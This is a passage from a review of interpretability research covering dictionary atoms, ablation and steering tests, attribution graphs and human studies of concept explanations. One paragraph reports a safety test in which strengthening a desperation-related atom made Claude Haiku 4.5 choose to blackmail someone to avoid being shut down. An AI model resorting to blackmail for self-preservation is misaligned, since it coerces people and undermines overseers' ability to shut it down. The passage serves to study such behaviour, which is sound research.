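BiJumpReLU, their own design, has one cut-off above zero and another below, so an atom can have a negative strength. It had the highest averages on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which included two image generators. Neurons reproduce the representation almost perfectly but are hard to tell apart, the opposite of the ReLU SAE. In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that 99.8% of their atoms met the condition for a unique description, compared with 68.2% of published SAE features and 0.5% of neurons.

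The comparison has some weaknesses. The published SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained on different data. The scores also depend heavily on the number of active atoms. Reducing it from 50 to 20 more than doubled the TopK score, partly because a smaller K makes the limit less strict.

A dictionary can also score high when its atoms are impossible to tell apart. Suppose each atom in a dictionary of 10,000 has an exact duplicate. Only 5,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs are duplicates, so the dictionary could score about 99.99% if the other pairs barely overlap. Yet every representation would have several equally good descriptions. The theorem applies only if the limit holds for the worst pair, and the score does not account for the worst pairs.

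Hu and colleagues also prove that if overlaps are small enough and the active strengths are not too uneven, some SAE encoder with cut-offs like theirs activates exactly the right atoms. Their theorem also states that this encoder rebuilds the representation exactly, but the proof covers only which atoms are active and whether they are positive or negative. The strengths the encoder assigns can still include interference from other active atoms. The theorem also doesn't show that training finds such an encoder.

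### Are distinguishable atoms easier to interpret?

Hu and colleagues also measured how often atoms have a single meaning. They sampled ten atoms from each SAE and up to ten inputs that activated each atom, then found the largest group of inputs that fit one specific meaning. If eight of ten inputs were about footwear, the atom scored 0.8. A language model scored the atoms for text, with manual checks, and people scored them for images.

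Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, distinguishability and single meaning had a rank correlation of 0.71. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.93. The 40 points come from only five designs, which differ in more than distinguishability. An SAE with fewer active atoms has a looser limit to meet, and each of its atoms may respond to a narrower range of inputs, which is easier to summarize. This could partly explain the correlation.

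### Matching atoms to a dictionary of meanings

HowNet, the expert-built database, breaks meaning into basic units called *sememes*. Hu and colleagues used the 2,135 sememes that apply to at least two English entries. They treated each sememe as the set of entries tagged with it, such as all those tagged "bacteria", and each atom as the set of entries that activate it. For each sememe, they searched the atoms of every layer for the one with the best F1 score, then looked for a combination of atoms that scored higher.

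| Model | Best single atom: F1 | Combination: F1 | Atoms in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.31 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.78 | 58 |

The best single atoms are usually too narrow. In Gemma 2 2B, 69% of the entries that activate the best atom belong to the sememe, but the atom covers only 23% of the sememe's entries. Combining atoms raises the coverage to 99% and leaves the 69% figure unchanged. The first-letter atoms were too broad, but Zhang and colleagues had required them to cover most cases of their letter.

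The combinations use OR, so a combination is active if any of its atoms is, and each atom contributes some of the entries. "Malawi" is a small example, with eight entries. Two atoms together cover all eight and add one more, "Kwacha", Malawi's currency.

### Composition or a flexible search?

Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer pieces of meaning that the model combines into human concepts. The search might also have produced these results because it had so many small sets to choose from that it could match almost any list.

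The search could choose from 3.8 million atoms, about 147,000 for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, for about 123,000 entries. For each sememe, the program kept up to 4,000 atoms for which at least half of the activating entries belonged to that sememe. It then repeatedly added the atom that raised F1 the most, stopping when no atom helped or it had chosen 800.

These rules are easy to satisfy. Even an arbitrary list of 100 unrelated entries could score well if, for each entry, there were an atom active only on that entry and one unrelated entry outside the list. Each of these atoms would qualify, because half of its entries are on the list and adding it raises F1. Together, the 100 atoms would cover the whole list and at most 100 other entries, for an F1 of at least 0.67. The real combinations scored about 0.8, but part of that score could come from the search itself. Hu and colleagues do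 not report how many such tiny atoms exist.

They checked whether searching across layers inflated the scores. If it did, combinations spread over more layers should score higher. The correlation between this spread and F1 was almost zero in all three models (0.025, 0.006 and −0.032), and a statistical test confirmed that any relationship was negligible.

This control does not test the effect of the number of atoms. A search could match an arbitrary list of entries using many small atoms from a few layers. Scores rose as Hu and colleagues allowed more atoms, though the gains shrank up to the limit of 800. They chose this limit using the same sememes on which they report the results. Sememes with more entries also needed more atoms, but that would be expected whether the atoms match human concepts or the search can fit arbitrary lists. Two tests would help to decide between these explanations,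 but Hu and colleagues report neither. One would run the same search on shuffled lists of entries. The other would choose the atoms using some of a sememe's entries and check whether they cover the rest.

The extra entries also provide some evidence, because a search that only reproduced HowNet's list would be unlikely to add correct entries that the list had left out. For "district" in Gemma 2 2B, 49 atoms covered 1,074 of the 1,076 entries and added 36 others, of which Hu and colleagues judged 24 to be clearly correct. For "bacteria", the search used 109 atoms for 371 entries and added 49 others, including "announcer", "free port" and "state funeral". They judged only five of those correct. The "district" atoms seem to have captured something general, while many of the "bacteria" atoms look like artifacts of fitting the list.

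Even if composition is real, a combination of 109 atoms is a poor substitute for a single atom called "bacteria". To tell whether the model was representing bacteria, someone would have to check all 109, and some would be active for other reasons.

### Concepts without words

Human vocabulary may be the wrong standard. Zhang and colleagues describe Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) as arguing that people and machines share some concepts but that each also has concepts the other lacks. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for the unshared concepts and teaching them to the model as new tokens. In Cammarata's similar account, the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects one shape they share, and it looks polysemantic only because people have no name for that shape.

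Zhang and colleagues argue that the two descriptions of this neuron are compatible. Its activating inputs form one closed set in the lattice, and that set contains two human concepts. The neuron is polysemantic relative to a vocabulary that contains "cat" and "car" but no word for the shape. The vertical-rail detector that Mu and Andreas found is similar.

This answer makes it too easy to say that a unit has one concept. If any set of inputs counts as a concept, every unit has exactly one by definition, even if the inputs that activate it have nothing in common. The claim that a unit tracks an unnamed pattern is meaningful only if someone can describe the pattern, verbally or otherwise, well enough to predict which new inputs will activate the unit. "The letter near the start" partly passes this test. The atoms that matched the letters were active on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter in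 second place but not first, and on only 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither place. A similar test for the cat-and-car neuron would be to draw the proposed shape on objects that are neither cats nor cars.

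## Does the network use the atoms in its own computation?

A unit can match a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the output. Suppose a scene classifier has one neuron that is active exactly when a photograph contains water and another that is active exactly when it contains sand. The next layer computes

beach score = 0 × water + 3 × sand

The water neuron has an IoU of 1 with its concept, but its outgoing weight is zero, so the network would give the same answers without it.

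Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model that uses two dictionary atoms for different questions. Both atoms respond to text about green and promote tokens related to green, and both were active when the model was asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second atom connects mainly to later atoms for hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this atom changed the answer to the code for blue.

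### Removing a unit

The most direct test is *ablation*, which means removing a unit and running the rest of the network as before. Setting the unit to zero can be misleading, because if a neuron's value is normally between 5 and 6, zero may disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to its concept. *Mean ablation* instead replaces the value with its average over a dataset. If the output changes, the network was relying on that value, but the change doesn't show what the unit represents, since a polysemantic neuron represents several concepts and ablation removes them all at once.

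Researchers can sometimes remove only part of a neuron. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into channels, each associated with a group of tokens. Removing a channel from the output weights made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel of the same neuron made those tokens 14% to 24% more frequent.

If the output doesn't change, another unit may have taken over. Suppose "water" is 1 when there is water in the photograph, a main neuron copies this value, and a backup neuron computes

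backup = ReLU(water − main)

The next layer adds the two neurons. Normally the main neuron is at 1 and the backup is at 0. Setting the main neuron to 0 raises the backup to 1, so the total stays the same. A researcher who removes only the main neuron would conclude that it has no effect, even though it normally supplies the whole total. Removing both neurons reveals the dependence, but the researcher has to know which neurons to remove together.

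Arora and colleagues use two tests on groups of neurons that help with this problem. *Faithfulness* is the share of the behaviour that remains when every unit outside the group is set to its average, and it should be close to 1. *Completeness* is the share that remains when each neuron in the group is set to its average, and despite the name, it should be close to 0. The main water neuron alone passes the first test but fails the second, because the backup preserves part of the behaviour.

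They applied both tests to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence templates, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder (SAE) atoms needed. The sentences were short and built from templates, so other behaviours may need many more neurons.

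### Setting and swapping values

*Steering* sets a unit to a chosen value to see whether it can produce an effect. Anthropic steered several similar-looking atoms related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model usually recognises this as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the atoms made it choose blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect.

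Steering can push a representation outside the range the network normally produces, so the effect may never occur in ordinary use. A successful edit also doesn't prove the atom is the right unit, since editing facts worked about as well with dictionaries kept close to random directions as with trained ones.

Swapping replaces the values of chosen units with the values they take on another input, which is a form of activation patching. It changes only those units directly, whereas the copy-paste examples change many neurons at once. Each new value is one the network produces on its own, although the combination may be new. A swap can test whether two outputs have a common cause.

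*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student project, tested whether a small Llama model uses the same internal rule to label objects and to state the rule. The model learned a rule such as "not a circle" from labelled examples, labelled a new object and then stated the rule. Swapping activations between runs with opposite labels sometimes reversed the label, but none of those swaps also changed the stated rule. If the model used the same internal rule for both tasks, some swaps should have changed both answers. The evidence is weak, because the project tested only two rules, with one run each, on a model that was poor at doing both tasks together.

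### Following the weights

A network's weights show which later units an atom can affect. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which tokens an atom promotes, then tested the predictions by removing 100 atoms per layer from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each atom on the text that activated it most, measuring the change in the score of the token it was predicted to promote most. For comparison, they removed another atom from the same layer that was active at the same position with similar strength but did not promote a coherent group of tokens.

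The atom chosen from the weights had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Its median effect on the token's score was 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other atom. This test is somewhat easy to pass, because there was little reason for the other atom to affect that token. It does show that later layers don't simply cancel the predicted effect, but a change in a token's score may not change the word the model produces.

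Many atoms promote no readable group of tokens, but Liu and Deng found that some of these have a specific effect on attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. They combined each atom's direction with the weights that determine which words the next layer's attention heads attend to, and picked out atoms predicted to focus a head's attention on a few others or to attract attention themselves. Removing atoms of the first kind typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparable atoms, and removing atoms of the second kind changed it 9 to 37 times as much.

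Weights alone can mislead because two atoms can have a strong connection but never be active together. Anthropic therefore ranks connections partly by how often the atoms are active together. To test whether this ranking helps, its researchers collected ten deliberately difficult groups of three to five similar-looking atoms. In each group, suppressing only one atom changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and a language model ranked the atoms by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 using the passages that activate each atom most, and 0.446 when it also had the tokens each atom promotes. This usual evidence for an atom's meaning was therefore only slightly better than guessing. Using the passages and each atom's connections to later atoms, the language model scored 0.381, and with all three kinds of evidence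 it scored 0.355.

### Attribution graphs for a production model

An *attribution graph* shows how much each atom active on a prompt contributes to later atoms and to the model's answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They first trained a dictionary of 30 million atoms to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. For each prompt, they calculated these contributions, removed the weakest connections, and grouped atoms with similar meanings by hand.

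One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In its graph, atoms for Dallas activate atoms for Texas, which combine with atoms for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributes. The graph describes the dictionary's approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas atoms weakened the Texas atoms but hardly affected the atoms for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas atoms and activated the California atoms from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than removing atoms and seeing the answer get worse, because the graph predicted the new answer.

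The graphs also showed steps that do not appear in the text. Before the model began a line to rhyme with "grab it", atoms for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" atoms made the model write a line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found atoms for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, the explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs include error terms for whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce, and they take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Almost every prompt involved several routes to the answer. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one route leads from Jordan to basketball and another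 from the word "sport" to sports in general.

Some of the tests could not have failed, because the method holds atoms at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which makes direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

### Simpler methods for known concepts

Even if a network uses an atom, there may be a better way to control the concept. According to Arora and colleagues, supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform sparse dictionaries. The studies they cite include AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The language-steering test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe and the classification tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* support the same conclusion.

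All these comparisons use known concepts, whereas Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown ones. In the Claude study, which supports this recommendation, Lindsey and colleagues note that simpler tools such as linear probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but that coming up with one is often harder. A researcher who had not thought to look for planned rhymes would not have trained a probe for them. Once an atom has suggested a hypothesis, a simpler method can often test it.

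### Reading formulas from the signs of weights

For small networks, researchers can sometimes read the computation from the weights without a dictionary. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit developed this approach in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025). They trained networks with one hidden layer to compute Boolean formulas and examined the signs of the weights.

A small network for "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)" has three neurons. Each neuron adds its inputs with weights of 1 or −1, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The network outputs "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.5.

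| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | + | + | + | + |
| Neuron 2 | + | + | − | − |
| Neuron 3 | − | − | + | + |

If a and b are true and the others false, neurons 1 and 2 each output 1, and the total of 2 is enough. If only a and c are true, only neuron 1 is active, and the total of 1 is too low. The group of neurons can distinguish these cases, although neuron 1 alone cannot. Inputs a and b have a plus in neurons 1 and 2, while c and d have one in neurons 1 and 3. These shared sets of neurons are the *codes* for the two clauses, so a reader can recover the formula from the signs. Adler and colleagues call this *feature channel coding*.

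In their trained networks, with clauses of four variables, rows with four positive weights for the same clause were more common than chance would predict. Space for such rows is limited. About half of the hidden neurons push the output towards "true", about half of their weights are positive, and each clause needs four positive weights per row. This leaves room for about

(neurons × inputs) ÷ (16 × clauses)

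rows per clause. With 32 of each, the limit is two, almost exactly what the networks reached. Errors began to accumulate when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2, so the codes help explain when the networks fail as well as how they work.

Adler and colleagues also trained networks to detect whether a string of bits contained four 1s in a row. They extracted the codes from the weights and used them to interpret the hidden neurons' activity. This interpretation gave the correct yes-or-no answer more than 92% of the time and the exact positions of all the matches 83% of the time, although the network had never been trained to output positions. It was less accurate than the network itself, which had error rates below 2%, partly because the extracted codes ignored the neurons that push towards "false".

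The approach doesn't yet extend to deep networks. If a known embedding scrambles the inputs, the first layer's weights look random, but multiplying them by the embedding matrix makes the codes visible again. Doing the same for a later layer requires knowing which features the previous layer computed and how it encoded them. Adler and colleagues outline a layer-by-layer procedure but have no general algorithm for this step. They suggest an SAE might supply the missing information.

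*The Sign Code* (2026) examines larger networks but studies the signs of activations instead of weights. Randomly flipping 20% of the signs reduced classification accuracy to chance. Replacing the size of every activation while keeping its sign did much less damage, and almost none in residual networks, a common design in which layers add to a running total. Much of the information needed for classification therefore seems to be binary, as logical atoms require. However, flipping a large value changes it by twice its size and can create patterns the network never produces on its own. To use the signs as an explanation, someone would also have to work out what thousands of them mean.

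### The smallest sets of concepts that matter

Single-unit tests can miss concepts that substitute for one another, so *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) searches for sets of concepts. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction whatever happens to the others. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction.

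Suppose water contributes 2 points, sand 3 and sky 2, and the answer is "beach" when the total is above 4. The abductive explanations are "sand and water" and "sand and sky". The contrastive explanations are "sand" alone and "water and sky" together. Removing only water leaves 5 points, so testing concepts one at a time would wrongly suggest that water is irrelevant.

To apply this to an image classifier, Canizales and colleagues get a direction for each concept from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. They erase a concept by removing its direction from the image's representation, then run the rest of the classifier. Checking every combination of concepts would take too long, so they assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one, which lets them check a set of concepts with one run.

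The assumption can fail when a concept lowers the score for the answer. If the photograph also contains a wall worth −2 points, the full score is 5 and the answer is still "beach". Sand and water alone also score 5, so they pass the quick check for sufficiency. But restoring the wall lowers their score to 3, and the only sufficient set is sand, water and sky. Canizales and colleagues report experimental support for the assumption in their models.

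They tested five classifiers on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images, with lists of 150 to 300 concepts. A single image could have hundreds of explanations. They analysed four cases in most detail, such as cat photographs that a model classified correctly. In each case, five or fewer explanations covered every image when they used at least one of the erasure methods. Short explanations usually applied to more images than long ones.

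A concept is "sufficient" here if the model keeps its answer when only the other concepts on the list are erased. In one model, "harbour" was sufficient in this sense for the answer "ship". The researchers' own erasure method leaves any information outside the listed directions in the representation, and that information may contribute to the answer.

The explanations can also reveal questionable evidence. One of the most common explanations for "ship" in CLIP combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. CLIP may be relying on an accidental cue, or its direction for "sausage" may also encode something else, such as shape. Erasing the direction shows that it affects the prediction, but doesn't show that "sausage" is the right label for it.

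## How much can a person learn about a model from its atoms and rules?

Even if an explanation is correct and the network uses its atoms, people may not be able to do much with it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. To find out whether an explanation provides this, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they can do with it, but they rarely do. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that a search of 18,254 papers on explainable AI found only 128 (0.7%) that included any evaluation with people.

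### Predicting a model's answers

One common test measures *simulatability*, or how much explanations help someone predict a model's outputs. In *ConSim* (2025), participants first read a description of the task, then study examples with the model's answers and, in some groups, explanations. Finally, they predict the model's answers on new examples.

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with 465 people. They compared their own explanations, which mark the image regions that switch on a network's predicates, with heatmaps, two earlier methods of discovering visual concepts (ACE and CRAFT), and no explanation. The table gives the share of the model's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over three sessions.

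| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 89% | 86% |
| Heatmap | 63% | 89% | 80% |
| ACE | 69% | 86% | 80% |
| CRAFT | 61% | 89% | 78% |
| VisionLogic | 85% | 98% | 84% |

VisionLogic did significantly better than every alternative in the husky task, where participants had to notice a bias in the model. In the otter task, which involved cues that untrained people would not expect, it did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but Geng and colleagues do not report a significant gain over giving no explanation. No method helped in the fox task, which tested whether participants understood the model's failures, the cases an auditor most wants to understand.

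Studies with people are expensive, so *ConSim* uses a language model instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can make their predictions without using the explanations. A good score from a language model is therefore weak evidence that a person would learn anything from them.

The form of an explanation also matters. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people a decision tree, a list of weights or both, and collected 27,600 responses about two small networks. Weights were more helpful for a network that rated wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects. Rules were more helpful for one that classified mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. People predicted answers less accurately when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them, but this drop did not occur with weights. They also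 found it easier to predict a network's answer than to choose an attribute to change to get a different one.

People can predict a model's decisions well without knowing how it makes them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people explanations of which features mattered, some of which were deliberately made less correct. People predicted worse when the explanations were moderately less correct, but reducing correctness further made little difference. Even fully correct explanations did not guarantee good predictions, and some people who predicted accurately described the model's rule incorrectly.

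### Making better decisions

Users often care less about predicting the model than about making the right decision with its help. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such decisions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items. The model, a concept bottleneck with six concepts, classified eight of the ten correctly.

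| Support | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People were more accurate when they saw the model's concepts than when they had no support, but not significantly more accurate than when they saw only the model's answer. Even the best groups did only slightly better than the model's 80%. The one clear benefit was in the email task, where people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

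People who could edit the concepts changed only 22% of the wrong ones in the email task and 33% in the sparrow task, and about a third of them never edited anything. Without those who never edited, the sparrow group's accuracy rises to 86%, compared with 79% for the model's answer alone, a difference that is just statistically significant. But this comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups, and people who choose to edit may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gain, because leaving out people who never edited made no difference in the email task.

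The original evidence that editing concepts helps came from an automated test, in which software replaced wrong concepts with correct ones. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had people do the editing. Among 104 blackjack players, seeing concepts raised accuracy from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one, but editing the concepts brought no significant gain.

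Furby and colleagues also tested 12 dermatology clinicians. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits to the concepts changed the model's diagnosis. The edits often made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the diagnosis, which suggests that the model weighs the concepts differently than clinicians do. On images where they made no edits, the clinicians agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images in the study. Furby and colleagues interpret this as too much trust in the model.

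A larger study of skin cancer found a small benefit. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with an AI's answer and then with its answer and an explanation based on medical concepts. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The explanations always came the second time the dermatologists saw the images, so some of the gain may come from the second look. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors tend not to remember medical images well. An earlier study, which showed every explanation instead of only the most confident one, found no significant gain.

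Other medical studies are even smaller. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies that tested concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants at six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. For prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, while a separate study with seven participants reported better understanding and more accurate scoring with interactive concepts.

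Theory also gives a reason to expect modest gains. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from an input and a prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already has both, because such a reader could work out everything the explanation contains. An explanation can therefore help real people only to the extent that they fall short of this ideal. In a medical example based on hospital data, perfect use of the patient's information would raise the expected score by about 0.12, or a quarter, compared with always making the same choice, and no explanation could add more than that.

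The proof assumes a reader who knows exactly how inputs relate to outcomes. An auditor still trying to find out how a model behaves does not know this and may have more to gain.

### Why a readable explanation can mislead

People prefer short explanations. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which participants wanted to see no more than 32 concepts, and Bogani and colleagues used six. But a short explanation has to leave things out. To explain one image, the current version of VisionLogic adds up the neurons' contributions, largest first, until the total gives the same answer as the network. This typically takes between one neuron for ResNet-50 and seven for Swin-T.

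Suppose three neurons contribute to the scores for "beach" and "lake shore":

| | Beach | Lake shore |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | 5 | 4.5 |

Neuron 1 alone already favours "beach", so the explanation includes only that neuron. Neuron 1 does make the largest contribution, but a reader would not learn from the explanation that the decision was close, or that the answer would have been "lake shore" without neuron 2.

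Longer explanations have a different problem, because each added atom can be wrong. If ten concept detectors are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To raise that to 95%, each detector would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, so ten detectors that are each 95% accurate could all be right anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two ever fail on the same input, to 95%, if they always fail together.

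The skin model that Furby and colleagues used predicts 22 concepts with an average accuracy of 91%. If the errors were independent and equally common, all 22 concepts would be right for only about 13% of images, yet the model's diagnosis is right 88% of the time. A wrong concept often leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so a correct diagnosis does not guarantee that the concepts behind it are correct. *ReCAP* (2026) also found that accurate diagnoses can come with unreliable explanations in systems that check concepts one at a time before making a diagnosis. Accounting for the detectors' error rates when choosing which concepts to check made the explanations shorter and much more reliable, with no loss of accuracy.

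Even the accuracy of a single concept can be misleading if the labels are wrong. Bogani and colleagues note that the CUB bird dataset labels concepts by species. A bird photographed from behind can therefore have the label "striped breast" even though its breast isn't visible.

The atoms may also fail to explain the behaviour an auditor is looking for. If a model behaves badly on 10 out of 10,000 inputs, a rule that misses all ten can still agree with the model 99.9% of the time. Similarly, the residual in Steerling accounts for about a tenth of the contributions to its predictions, but its size does not indicate whether it matters for a particular behaviour.

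Rare concepts are especially easy to miss. In the synthetic tests, sparse autoencoders mostly recovered the common atoms. A person who inspects 1,000 random inputs also has less than a 10% chance of seeing a particular concept that appears in one of every 10,000.

A clear name can inspire more confidence in a neuron than the evidence supports. Dalal and colleagues found that their "cross walk" neuron was active for 91% of images with a pedestrian crossing and 29% of images without one. If 50 out of 1,000 street photographs contain a crossing, the neuron will, at those rates, be active for about 46 of them and about 276 of the others, so only 14% of the photographs that activate it contain a crossing.

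Studies of written explanations suggest that people don't make this kind of correction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to a correct answer raised people's accuracy from 67% to 78%, but adding one to a wrong answer made them less accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%). Concepts may work somewhat differently, because users can sometimes see that one is wrong. In both experiments by Bogani and colleagues, people who edited concepts rated the model lower on one question about its ability than people who saw only its answers did.

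### Finding and confirming a fault

An explanation can still help an auditor decide what to test. For example, Bykov and colleagues linked one neuron to both Chinese watermarks and the class "carton". An auditor could remove the watermarks from photographs of boxes and check whether the network still recognises the boxes.

Hesse and colleagues ran a test of this kind by placing coloured patches, which their network associated with benign skin lesions, beside malignant lesions. The test confirmed that the network still relied on the patches after a standard correction. But the researchers had known about the patches from the start, so the test does not show that an explanation would have revealed them.

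### Querying and correcting a network in logic

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes a logical language in which people can both query a network and correct it, whereas most explanation methods offer no direct way to fix a fault. The user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a simple classifier to recognise the concept from the network's representations. Software can then score how well a formula in this language fits the network's behaviour, from 0 to 1.

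For an image classifier, the formula "if it is horse-like and striped, then it is a zebra" scored 0.98 over 3,000 images. The network also classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. To change this, the researchers added a rule and trained the network further:

if horse-like AND striped AND NOT black-and-white, then NOT zebra

The rule's score rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five rounds of training. For the quagga, the score for "zebra" fell to 0.08, while the score for "horse-like AND striped" was still 0.97.

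The same approach can address unfair treatment. In a second example, the researchers found signs that a model treated men and women differently. They grouped people by the risk the model assigned them, then added a rule that men and women in matching groups should have the same outcome. After further training, models using data on income, credit risk and reoffending met measures of fairness without becoming less accurate. But if the rule applies to group averages, it does not ensure that two similar people get the same result.

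The main advantage of this approach is that a person can state a correction precisely and measure whether the network follows it. But a network can follow a rule for the wrong reason, as in a reasoning shortcut. For example, it could satisfy the quagga rule by starting to treat brown stripes as black and white, and still call the animal a zebra. The paper proposes continuing to question the network about its concepts and adding rules where necessary. This depends on someone thinking of the right exceptions, and the researchers chose the quagga themselves. The paper leaves applying the method to large language models for future research.

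### Could a whole world-model be readable?

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes the more ambitious goal of reading an AI's entire *world-model*, the part that represents what the world contains and how it works. The essay argues that many parts of an advanced AI would need to use the world-model, so the concepts in it would have to share a consistent format. Anyone who worked out the format could read all the concepts together instead of one at a time. They could also define the AI's goals in terms of those concepts, rather than something easier to measure.

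The essay acknowledges evidence against a unified world-model in current language models. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does so when asked about the tower but does not mention the tower when asked about Rome. The essay suggests that such a world-model may exist but remain undiscovered, or may form only in more capable systems. Either could be true, but both make the idea hard to test now. The reusable words and roles that McCoy and colleagues found in language models support the idea of a consistent format, though only for simple, regular inputs.

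A related proposal is to build a separate world-model that has no goals and is readable from the start. Its supporters point out that people understand complicated things by breaking them into parts, such as a body into organs and organs into cells. They expect the shortest complete description of the world to reuse parts in the same way. If so, a program that searched for the shortest description in a readable language, such as Python, would have to define each new concept in terms of simpler ones, and a person could follow the definitions step by step.

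Critics object that much human knowledge is not symbolic either. People can ride a bicycle, recognise a face or speak grammatically without being able to state the rules they follow. Supporters reply that people can still put an enormous amount into words, including all of published science, so a world-model that was readable to the same extent would be very valuable. Critics answer that science accumulates through what researchers can communicate, but individual discoveries often depend on judgement that nobody can put into words. A system limited to readable steps might therefore be much less capable than an ordinary network. Short programs can also be hard to understand, so the shortest description might not be readable.

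Networks may also use methods that people would not think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small Transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic used for hours on a clock, using Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, but they could write it down as mathematics, so even an unfamiliar method can be expressed in symbols.
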